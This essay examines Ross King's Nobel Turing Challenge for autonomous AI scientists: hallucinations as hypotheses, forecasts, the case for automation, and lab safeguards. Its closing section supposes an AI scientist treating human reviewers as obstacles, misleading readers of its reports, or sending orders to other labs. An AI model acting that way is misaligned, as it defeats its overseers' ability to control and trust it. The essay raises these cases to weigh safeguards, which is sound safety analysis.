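AI researchers call a language model's fluent but false statements hallucinations. In his Cambridge opinion piece, King makes the same argument as in the 2023 workshop notes, that experiments will separate true statements from false ones. "Hallucinations are hypotheses," he writes. The argument has some merit, because the source of an idea doesn't affect the result of a fair test, and a model that only repeated the published record would never propose anything new.

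His survey is much stricter, requiring a hypothesis to do more than make a testable statement. It should explain observations, predict new phenomena or identify an unrecognised regularity, and an experiment must be able to separate it from its rivals. A random false statement will rarely do any of this. Training on more scientific text doesn't prevent false statements either. Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million papers and other scientific texts, still invented references and made false claims in an authoritative tone. Its developers withdrew the public demo shortly after releasing it.

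The larger difficulty is the time that testing takes. If Genesis reached its target of 1,000 experimental cycles a day and tested one hypothesis in each, it would need almost three years to test a million hypotheses.

Even then the results would need more work. Suppose that one in a thousand of those hypotheses is true, and that the test detects 80% of the true ones but wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. It would pass about 800 true hypotheses and 50,000 false ones. So the quality of the hypotheses before they reach the laboratory matters a lot.

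A clever choice of experiments can reduce the burden. If the million hypotheses are rival answers to one question, and each experiment reliably rules out half of those that remain, 20 experiments are enough. King writes the ideal strategy as

V(H) = minₑ [ c(e) + Σₒ P(o | e, H) V(Hₑ,ₒ) ]

Here V(H) is the expected cost of telling apart the hypotheses in the set H, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and Hₑ,ₒ is the set of hypotheses that remain after experiment e has outcome o. The best experiment minimizes the sum of its own cost and the expected cost of the remaining work. Finding it exactly is infeasible in general, so real systems use shortcuts, such as choosing the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most.

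BATCHIE, a system that chooses drug combinations to test, made useful predictions in a screen of 206 drugs and 16 cell lines from about 4% of the possible experiments. Shortcuts like this depend on the hypotheses being related to one another, so hallucinations about unrelated subjects would mostly need separate tests.

King notes that a false sentence is merely undesirable, whereas an incorrect command from a language model controlling a robot can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. Testing the command by experiment is no safeguard, because running the experiment causes the damage. He therefore wants separate software to check each procedure against the equipment, the available stock and the safety rules before anything moves, as well as physical interlocks that the AI cannot override. This supports a more modest claim than the slogan, namely that hallucinations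 can be an easy source of ideas if a good filter screens them before they reach the laboratory.

### From routine work to Einstein

King told Robohub that scientific ability lies on a continuum from current technology, through the average person, to "grandmasters of science" such as Newton, Darwin and Einstein. He argues that if there is no sharp cutoff, faster computers, better algorithms and better data should eventually enable machines to surpass the best human scientists.

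Thomas Kuhn's view of science, which the 2023 workshop discussed, gives a reason to expect a cutoff. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework. In a scientific revolution they replace the framework, and different questions become important. King sees a danger that machines will stay within the old framework, because training a model to predict existing papers rewards it for agreeing with them. A model that reproduced the literature perfectly, he writes, might never produce a revolution. In the interview he said AI systems could not see deep analogies and were nowhere near clever enough to do what Einstein did in 1905, starting from a puzzle about electricity and magnets.

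A result in his August survey suggests that the remark about analogies was too pessimistic. An OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. It used a connection between geometry and algebraic number theory that experts had missed. The connection is deep, although both fields already existed and the model did not have to invent a new framework.

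Nobel-quality work does not always require a revolution, either. The prize for AlphaFold rewarded a solution to a problem that biochemists had worked on for decades. Even if Kuhn is right, a machine could make Nobel-quality discoveries within existing frameworks, though it would be harder to call that machine the equal of Einstein.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a different objection. He told Scientific American that researchers' lived experience helps them work out basic principles, while AI systems learn about the world only through the data people give them. He accepts that AI can speed up science but dismisses as hype the idea that it could make Nobel-worthy discoveries without human scientists. King concedes part of this, saying of a language model that "it doesn't even know what it's doing is science". A robotic laboratory does let a system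 act on the world and observe the results, though moving liquids between plates provides only very limited experience.

Kambhampati's evidence includes an experiment from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict their positions. It predicted the orbits accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its predictions were poor, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts.

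In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. The researchers used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that their model learned to cope with small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also cut the number of past positions the model could use from 100 to two, they could read the gravitational force from its internal activity almost perfectly.

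The last change works because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A model that receives only the last two positions has to work out something close to a in order to predict well. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the law had this form. They also knew to look for force, and the network never wrote down an equation. Vafa and colleagues had warned, moreover, that finding a quantity inside a network does not prove the network uses it when it meets a new task.

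The orbit study is therefore no longer good evidence that transformers cannot represent a physical mechanism, and the repair did not involve any lived experience. But the study still poses a problem for King's continuum, because it shows that better prediction does not always bring a system closer to the kind of understanding that made Newton famous. The version that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the version that represented forces, as Newton did. Anyone selecting models by accuracy alone would have chosen the version that fitted ellipses.

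### What full autonomy requires

AI can help human scientists even if most of these premises are only partly true, because people can choose a narrow problem, supply the relevant knowledge, notice a broken instrument and reject silly hypotheses. When people do this work, the abstractness of science and the narrowness of its problems are good reasons to expect AI to be useful, whether or not a machine could ever match Einstein.

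A fully autonomous AI scientist would have to do all of this itself. Nature's honesty would still make errors discoverable, but the system would need to trace each failed prediction to its cause and filter out its own hallucinations before they reached a robot. The narrowness of scientific problems would help much less, since the system would have to find relevant facts outside its field and decide which problems were worth solving. King's continuum would also have to extend at least as far as Nobel-quality discoveries. The best evidence for that so far comes from mathematics, where a system can check its answers without waiting for an experiment.

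## When King expects success, and why he wants it despite the risks

King has made several remarks, mostly to journalists, about whether the challenge will succeed by 2050. They show that he has grown more confident since large language models took off, but he doesn't seem to have published a probability.

### King's forecasts

King told AIhub in spring 2026, in an interview Robohub later republished, that just before and during the pandemic he had thought the chance of meeting the target was falling. So he was becoming less hopeful about the deadline just as the challenge got going, when the London workshop took place in February 2020. Language models changed his mind. When Ohlsson (2024) asked him in *He wants to teach robots to do Nobel Prize-level research* whether the challenge would meet its date, King answered "I think so" and said the likelihood had recently risen quite a lot.

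Two weeks later, in October 2024, the newspaper Dawn reported that King conceded the AI systems of the day were far from Nobel-worthy and would need to become "much more intelligent". This is compatible with his earlier remark, since 2050 was still 26 years away.

King made his boldest forecast in October 2025, when he told Scientific American it was "almost certain" that AI systems would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether this would take 50 years or 10. That range runs from 2035 to 2075, so he was almost certain of success eventually, but not necessarily by the 2050 deadline. If every year in the range were equally likely, the chance of success by 2050 would be only about 38%, though King probably did not mean the range that literally.

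In the AIhub interview, he said language models had made the 2050 target "much more likely" but would not be enough by themselves. He also said AI was not yet close to generating research questions and directing research. A few months later, the abstract of his August 2026 survey described progress as "ahead of schedule".

The survey lists milestones, but King gives no dates for them, so it is hard to know what schedule he means. AI systems should reliably extract claims and evidence from papers, formally check experimental procedures before a robot runs them, and recover from failed experiments. Different laboratories should reproduce the results independently. Later, systems should invent new kinds of experiment and recognise when an instrument is inadequate. The most plausible reading is that AI has come further than King expected when the challenge began, and his expectations then were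 low.

The results of autumn 2026 came after the survey and support its optimism. In the spring, King had said that AI on its own was not yet better than human scientists. After the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, that is no longer true of some parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science. The early end of his range, 2035, now looks more realistic, at least for discoveries that a proof can settle.

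Several of King's milestones concern laboratory work. People still did the laboratory work after Claude's search found the ART enzyme system. King complained to AIhub that many AI companies have done so well with simulations that they don't appreciate the need to test ideas in a laboratory.

### Other people's forecasts

Sam Rodriques, who heads the San Francisco research lab FutureHouse, makes a much bolder prediction than King. He told Scientific American that AI in science will come in three waves, in which it first assists people with specific tasks, then develops and evaluates hypotheses from papers and data, and finally asks its own questions and runs its own experiments. He expects a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", most likely in materials science or in diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

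FutureHouse is trying to build the third kind of system, so he has a stake in the forecast. It is at least easy to check. Parkinson's and Alzheimer's are odd choices for such a short deadline, though, because they progress slowly and it takes years to show that a treatment works. An AI system could find the decisive idea by 2030 without anyone knowing until later.

The best-known counterevidence comes from Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He and his colleagues tested 57 AI agents, which completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time. The agents succeeded only 1% of the time when they had to come up with an idea, plan and run an experiment, analyse the data and produce a full report.

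The gap between these numbers is less mysterious than it looks. Suppose a project consists of n steps, and the agent completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole project is then

P = pⁿ

If an agent has a 70% chance of getting each step right, a 1% success rate corresponds to a project of about 13 steps. At 95% per step, the agent would complete the same project about half the time. This is only a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and a good agent can go back and fix a mistake. But it suggests that a score of 1% can improve very quickly, and that an agent that is right 95% of the time at every step can still fail at half of its projects.

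Downey's figure is from 2025, and newer models have overtaken the systems it describes. The ART search shows that agents can now carry a long computational project through to a real finding. We can't calculate a new success rate from it without knowing how many similar searches found nothing.

Yolanda Gil, who helped start the challenge, thinks the timing depends on funding. She says an AI scientist must be able to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning, and she thinks language models have drawn attention away from research on this. If that continues, she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to be a long way off. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against her view, since they came from two of the companies that have invested most in language models. She may still be right about laboratory science, where a system has to decide which experiments to run on scarce equipment. King agrees more with Gil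 than with Rodriques about method, since he also thinks language models need other components, but he is more optimistic about the date.

The Nobel laureates whom Times Higher Education interviewed in July 2026 disagreed with one another. Michael Levitt, a chemistry laureate at Stanford, said AI had gone from being like a junior research assistant to being like a colleague. He predicted that robots would do all experiments in less than ten years, with graduate students still designing them. Craig Mello, a laureate in medicine, thought AI might eventually run whole research programmes without people.

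Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, does not expect AI to matter more than people in Nobel-winning research in his lifetime. He thinks that when answers become plentiful, choosing the right question becomes the hard part. Yet his own laboratory has benefited greatly from AI. Developing a crystal that absorbs carbon dioxide from the air used to take a team three to ten years. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half on the chemistry and the checks they needed. Most of its suggestions were obvious, but a few would never have occurred to them, and within two weeks, after three rounds of experiments, they had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported.

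In AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), two of the 2026 laureates in medicine similarly welcomed AI as a tool but warned against relying on it entirely. Winning a Nobel Prize gives them some insight into what such work requires, but less into how fast AI will improve.

### The argument from need

King wants AI scientists because he thinks the world needs more science than people can supply. In his Cambridge opinion piece, he argues that science has given billions of people better lives than the kings of past centuries had, but that climate change, pandemics, poverty and cancer remain. Countries might be able to overcome these problems if they all shared their technology and resources, but such collaboration has no historical precedent, and current politics gives little hope of it. King thinks the best remaining hope is to make science and technology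 more productive, and that the "only feasible way" to do this is to combine AI with laboratory automation.

The claim about history is too strong unless King means sharing nearly everything. Countries on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both efforts were cheap compared with their benefits. King told Ohlsson that sharing on the scale he has in mind would require people in rich countries to accept a lower standard of living, and he is probably right that they won't do so voluntarily.

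King's remark that existing technology might be enough raises a bigger difficulty. If so, the main obstacle is distribution, which will also hold back new discoveries. In King's own work, for example, Eve found that triclosan, a common antibacterial compound, acts against the parasite that causes a deadly form of malaria. King was frustrated that this had not led to a drug. He said researchers lacked the money to develop one, and drug companies saw no profit in it because the patients were too poor to pay. A faster Eve would have found more such compounds without making them more profitable to develop.

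King's partial answer is that better technology reduces how much generosity the world needs. A solar panel or battery that costs less than the alternative will spread because people want to save money. He names both as areas where AI could bring quick gains. The argument from need is therefore fairly strong for clean energy and weaker for neglected diseases, where somebody has to pay for treatments that make no profit. He accepts that better technology would not make people treat one another well. He told AIhub that if they still behaved badly, the fault would lie with human beings and no longer with constraints in the world.

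King also argues that people are getting worse at science, citing a fall in the average economic benefit per scientist. He gave no source for this. *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a 2023 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists "claims of slowing research productivity" among its reasons for studying the subject.

The average benefit per scientist can fall without scientists getting worse. If the number of scientists doubles and the total benefit rises by half, the benefit per scientist falls by a quarter. Researchers may also have solved the easier problems first, in which case AI scientists will face the harder ones too. A falling average does support the more modest point that keeping up the present rate of progress will take more and more effort, which is enough for King's purpose.

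His claim that only AI can provide this effort rests mostly on cost. He compares a professor with a few postdocs and students to a cottage industry, and he wants factories. He named Adam partly after Adam Smith for this reason. Robots work at night, and a developer who has built one AI scientist can build a hundred.

But King also describes obstacles to productive science that have nothing to do with a lack of machines. He told AIhub that British research councils became more conservative after the financial crisis. Applicants once had to write two pages on how their work would make Britain richer or healthier, and he wondered what Alan Turing would have written. His survey adds that scientists get little reward for checking one another's results. Governments could change these rules without AI, so "only feasible way" is an exaggeration, though AI may well offer the larger gain.

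The argument also supports AI in science more clearly than it supports autonomous AI scientists. Yaghi's group went from years to weeks while people still chose the problem and judged the answer. To show that the world needs the full Nobel Turing Challenge, King has to argue that human attention will become the limit. His best example is the cell, because even yeast has thousands of interacting genes, proteins and metabolites, and no person can keep track of every dependency in a detailed model of it. For a problem like that, people may have to let AI do more than the calculations.

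### More output, less understanding

Some researchers doubt that more output would mean better science. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, argued in a 2024 article that heavy reliance on AI was already introducing errors and could crowd out other approaches. According to Scientific American, they warned that scientists would "produce more but understand less". The chemistry laureate Walter Gilbert similarly worries that researchers who consult the same models will converge on the same questions. Some young scientists at the meeting where he spoke said they felt pressure to test AI-generated hypotheses instead of pursuing riskier ideas.

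In his survey, King hopes AI will bring cognitive diversity, or ways of thinking that human scientists would miss because their training is so similar. A machine has no reputation to protect and no career invested in a theory. But he concedes that models trained on human writing absorb human fashions and prejudices, and he warns of an "industrialisation of error" in which one faulty model repeats the same mistake in thousands of results.

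His remedy is for an AI scientist to combine different kinds of model, trained on different material, and include critics that search for evidence against the favoured theory. When the components disagree, the system should find out why and choose an experiment that distinguishes between their answers, rather than average them. This is a sensible design for one system, but thousands of laboratories could still buy the same one. King also proposes "virtual research councils", software that would divide computing and laboratory time among competing projects and reserve some for speculative work and replication. These councils would also need to differ from one another, or one program's way of choosing projects would shape a large part of science.

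King's criterion of explanation helps most with the worry about understanding. If an AI scientist qualifies only when people who learn from it perform measurably better, it can't succeed by producing results that nobody understands. But companies that want a useful drug have little reason to run such a test.

The loss of training may be harder to fix. Messeri says AI is taking over tasks that junior scientists learn from, while research budgets are shrinking. Levitt, who is enthusiastic about AI, admits that professors may hire fewer students and postdocs, which could block the next generation of scientists. King calls the problem an automation paradox. As machines improve, people practise less, but they still have to step in when something unusual or dangerous happens. Someone who has never run an experiment by hand may not see why an automated one has failed.

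He wants universities to redesign scientific education instead of preserving inefficient jobs. Students should learn to check machine-generated results, recognise when a model is handling cases unlike its training data, and know which decisions they should not delegate. He told Ohlsson that students could have personal AI tutors, and that scientists and teachers had no right to be paid forever if machines were more productive.

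This is clearer about what future scientists should know than about how they will learn it. King himself says that judgement comes from routine work, and a course on model failure can't replace the experience of making mistakes in the lab. Trainees could repeat some automated experiments by hand, which would also provide an independent check on the machines. This would cost money, and laboratories focused only on efficiency would be tempted to skip it.

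### The Stockholm Declaration

King's first organised response to the risks came out of the October 2023 workshop at Rånäs Castle, where participants decided to prepare a statement on the ethical use of AI in science. In *The Stockholm Declaration on AI for Science*, King, Kitano and colleagues promise transparency, fairness and respect for privacy. They also promise to avoid bias and discrimination, recognise the need for oversight and "safeguards against potential misuse", and commit to using AI against problems such as climate change, disease and inequality.

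The undated declaration carries the names of King, Kitano, Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa and Stefan Kramer of the University of Mainz. On 22 February 2024, the four made the case for signing it in a letter to *Nature*, *Stockholm declaration on AI ethics* (King, Scassa and colleagues, 2024). Four days later, in his Cambridge piece, King urged all scientists working with AI to sign.

The declaration is a weak safeguard. It does not specify any dangerous experiments that signatories would refuse to run, who would provide the oversight, or what would happen to someone who broke the pledge. It also includes a forecast that AI can fully automate Nobel-worthy achievements by 2050, so a scientist who supported every ethical commitment but doubted the date could not endorse the commitments without also endorsing the forecast.

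### The safeguards in the 2026 survey

According to the survey, King wants people to choose the goals of research. An AI scientist may form its own questions within a domain, but deciding which objectives are socially desirable is a political and ethical matter. The communities that bear the risks should have a say.

This division is clear at the extremes but less so in between. Suppose people tell a system to reduce deaths from malaria, and it decides to study how to wipe out a species of mosquito. It has chosen a scientific question within its assigned goal, but the choice has ethical consequences that its operators may not have considered. This difficulty grows at Level 5, where the system is supposed to identify important problems by itself. Regular human review of its research plans would help, but would make it somewhat less autonomous.

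King also asks each institution to draw up a responsibility map before it switches on an autonomous system. The map would list who may authorise each class of experiment, monitor it, suspend the system, verify the conclusions and investigate failures, and who is legally accountable. He rejects the idea that whoever presses the last button is to blame for everything, because a model's developer may know of a flaw that the user can't see. He also objects to placing a nominal approver at the end of an automated process without the time or knowledge to refuse.

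He relies on ordinary safety engineering for the laboratory. Besides the physical interlocks, he wants emergency stops that work independently of the AI, because a planner can combine individually permitted steps into a dangerous sequence. He also wants hazardous or irreversible actions to require explicit human approval.

That requirement becomes hard to meet at the scale he hopes for. If Genesis ran 1,000 experimental cycles a day and 1% of them needed approval, someone would have to make ten decisions a day, which is manageable. A network of a thousand such laboratories would require 10,000 decisions a day. King proposes adjusting oversight to the danger and to the system's record, and increasing autonomy only after a system has proved reliable at a lower level. This seems right, but it could delay the challenge, and he does not discuss what should happen if safety and the 2050 date conflict.

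Interlocks do little against deliberate misuse. King thinks the special danger of AI scientists is that they can combine knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical execution in one system. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs all four. He cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that general-purpose AI can already give detailed laboratory instructions and troubleshooting relevant to such weapons, but that the effect on the actual risk was uncertain.

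He therefore wants several barriers, so that one failure does not remove all protection. Developers should test for hazardous abilities before release and give the most sensitive ones only to verified users. Institutions should review dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for both good and harm. Suppliers of DNA and chemicals should screen orders, and AI systems should be limited in what they can buy or synthesise. He opposes blanket secrecy because the same knowledge helps people develop medicines and defences.

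His last major worry is that power will be concentrated in a "new scientific aristocracy" of states, companies and universities that own the best AI scientists, choose which questions to study and perhaps patent huge numbers of molecules and materials. He wants governments to fund computing, data and automated laboratories as shared facilities, as they do telescopes and synchrotrons. This concern became more pressing in autumn 2026 because the most striking results came from private companies using their own models. A public laboratory would give other scientists robots and instruments, but those scientists would still depend on the companies for the strongest AI unless governments also paid for access or for open alternatives.

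### Losing control of an AI scientist

King has said little about AI systems that escape human control. Ohlsson reports that King is not afraid of AI developing into an evil being with its own will and agenda, and worries more about people using it to make biological weapons. Critics have told him that he did a terrible thing by building robot scientists. He replies that science can do both good and harm but has generally benefited humanity, and that there is an obligation to try to stop climate change and help the poor.

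That reply weighs benefits against misuse but doesn't address loss of control, where a system works against its operators. The survey's chapter on governance doesn't address it either, though it covers accidents, misuse and concentrated power in detail. A system could work against its operators without malice if it pursued a badly specified objective and treated a human reviewer as an obstacle. King's argument that nature is honest doesn't answer this concern, because it applies to what the AI scientist studies and not to the AI scientist itself.

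Several of King's safeguards would still help, whether the danger came from a criminal, a software fault or the AI's own plans: independent emergency stops, tamper-resistant logs, limits on purchasing and the power to suspend a system at once. They work best inside a laboratory whose equipment the institution controls. They would do much less to stop a system from misleading the people who read its reports or sending an order to another laboratory. King's planned worldwide network, in which AI scientists would find laboratories and submit experiments to them automatically, would make it easier to send such orders unless every site enforced the same limits.
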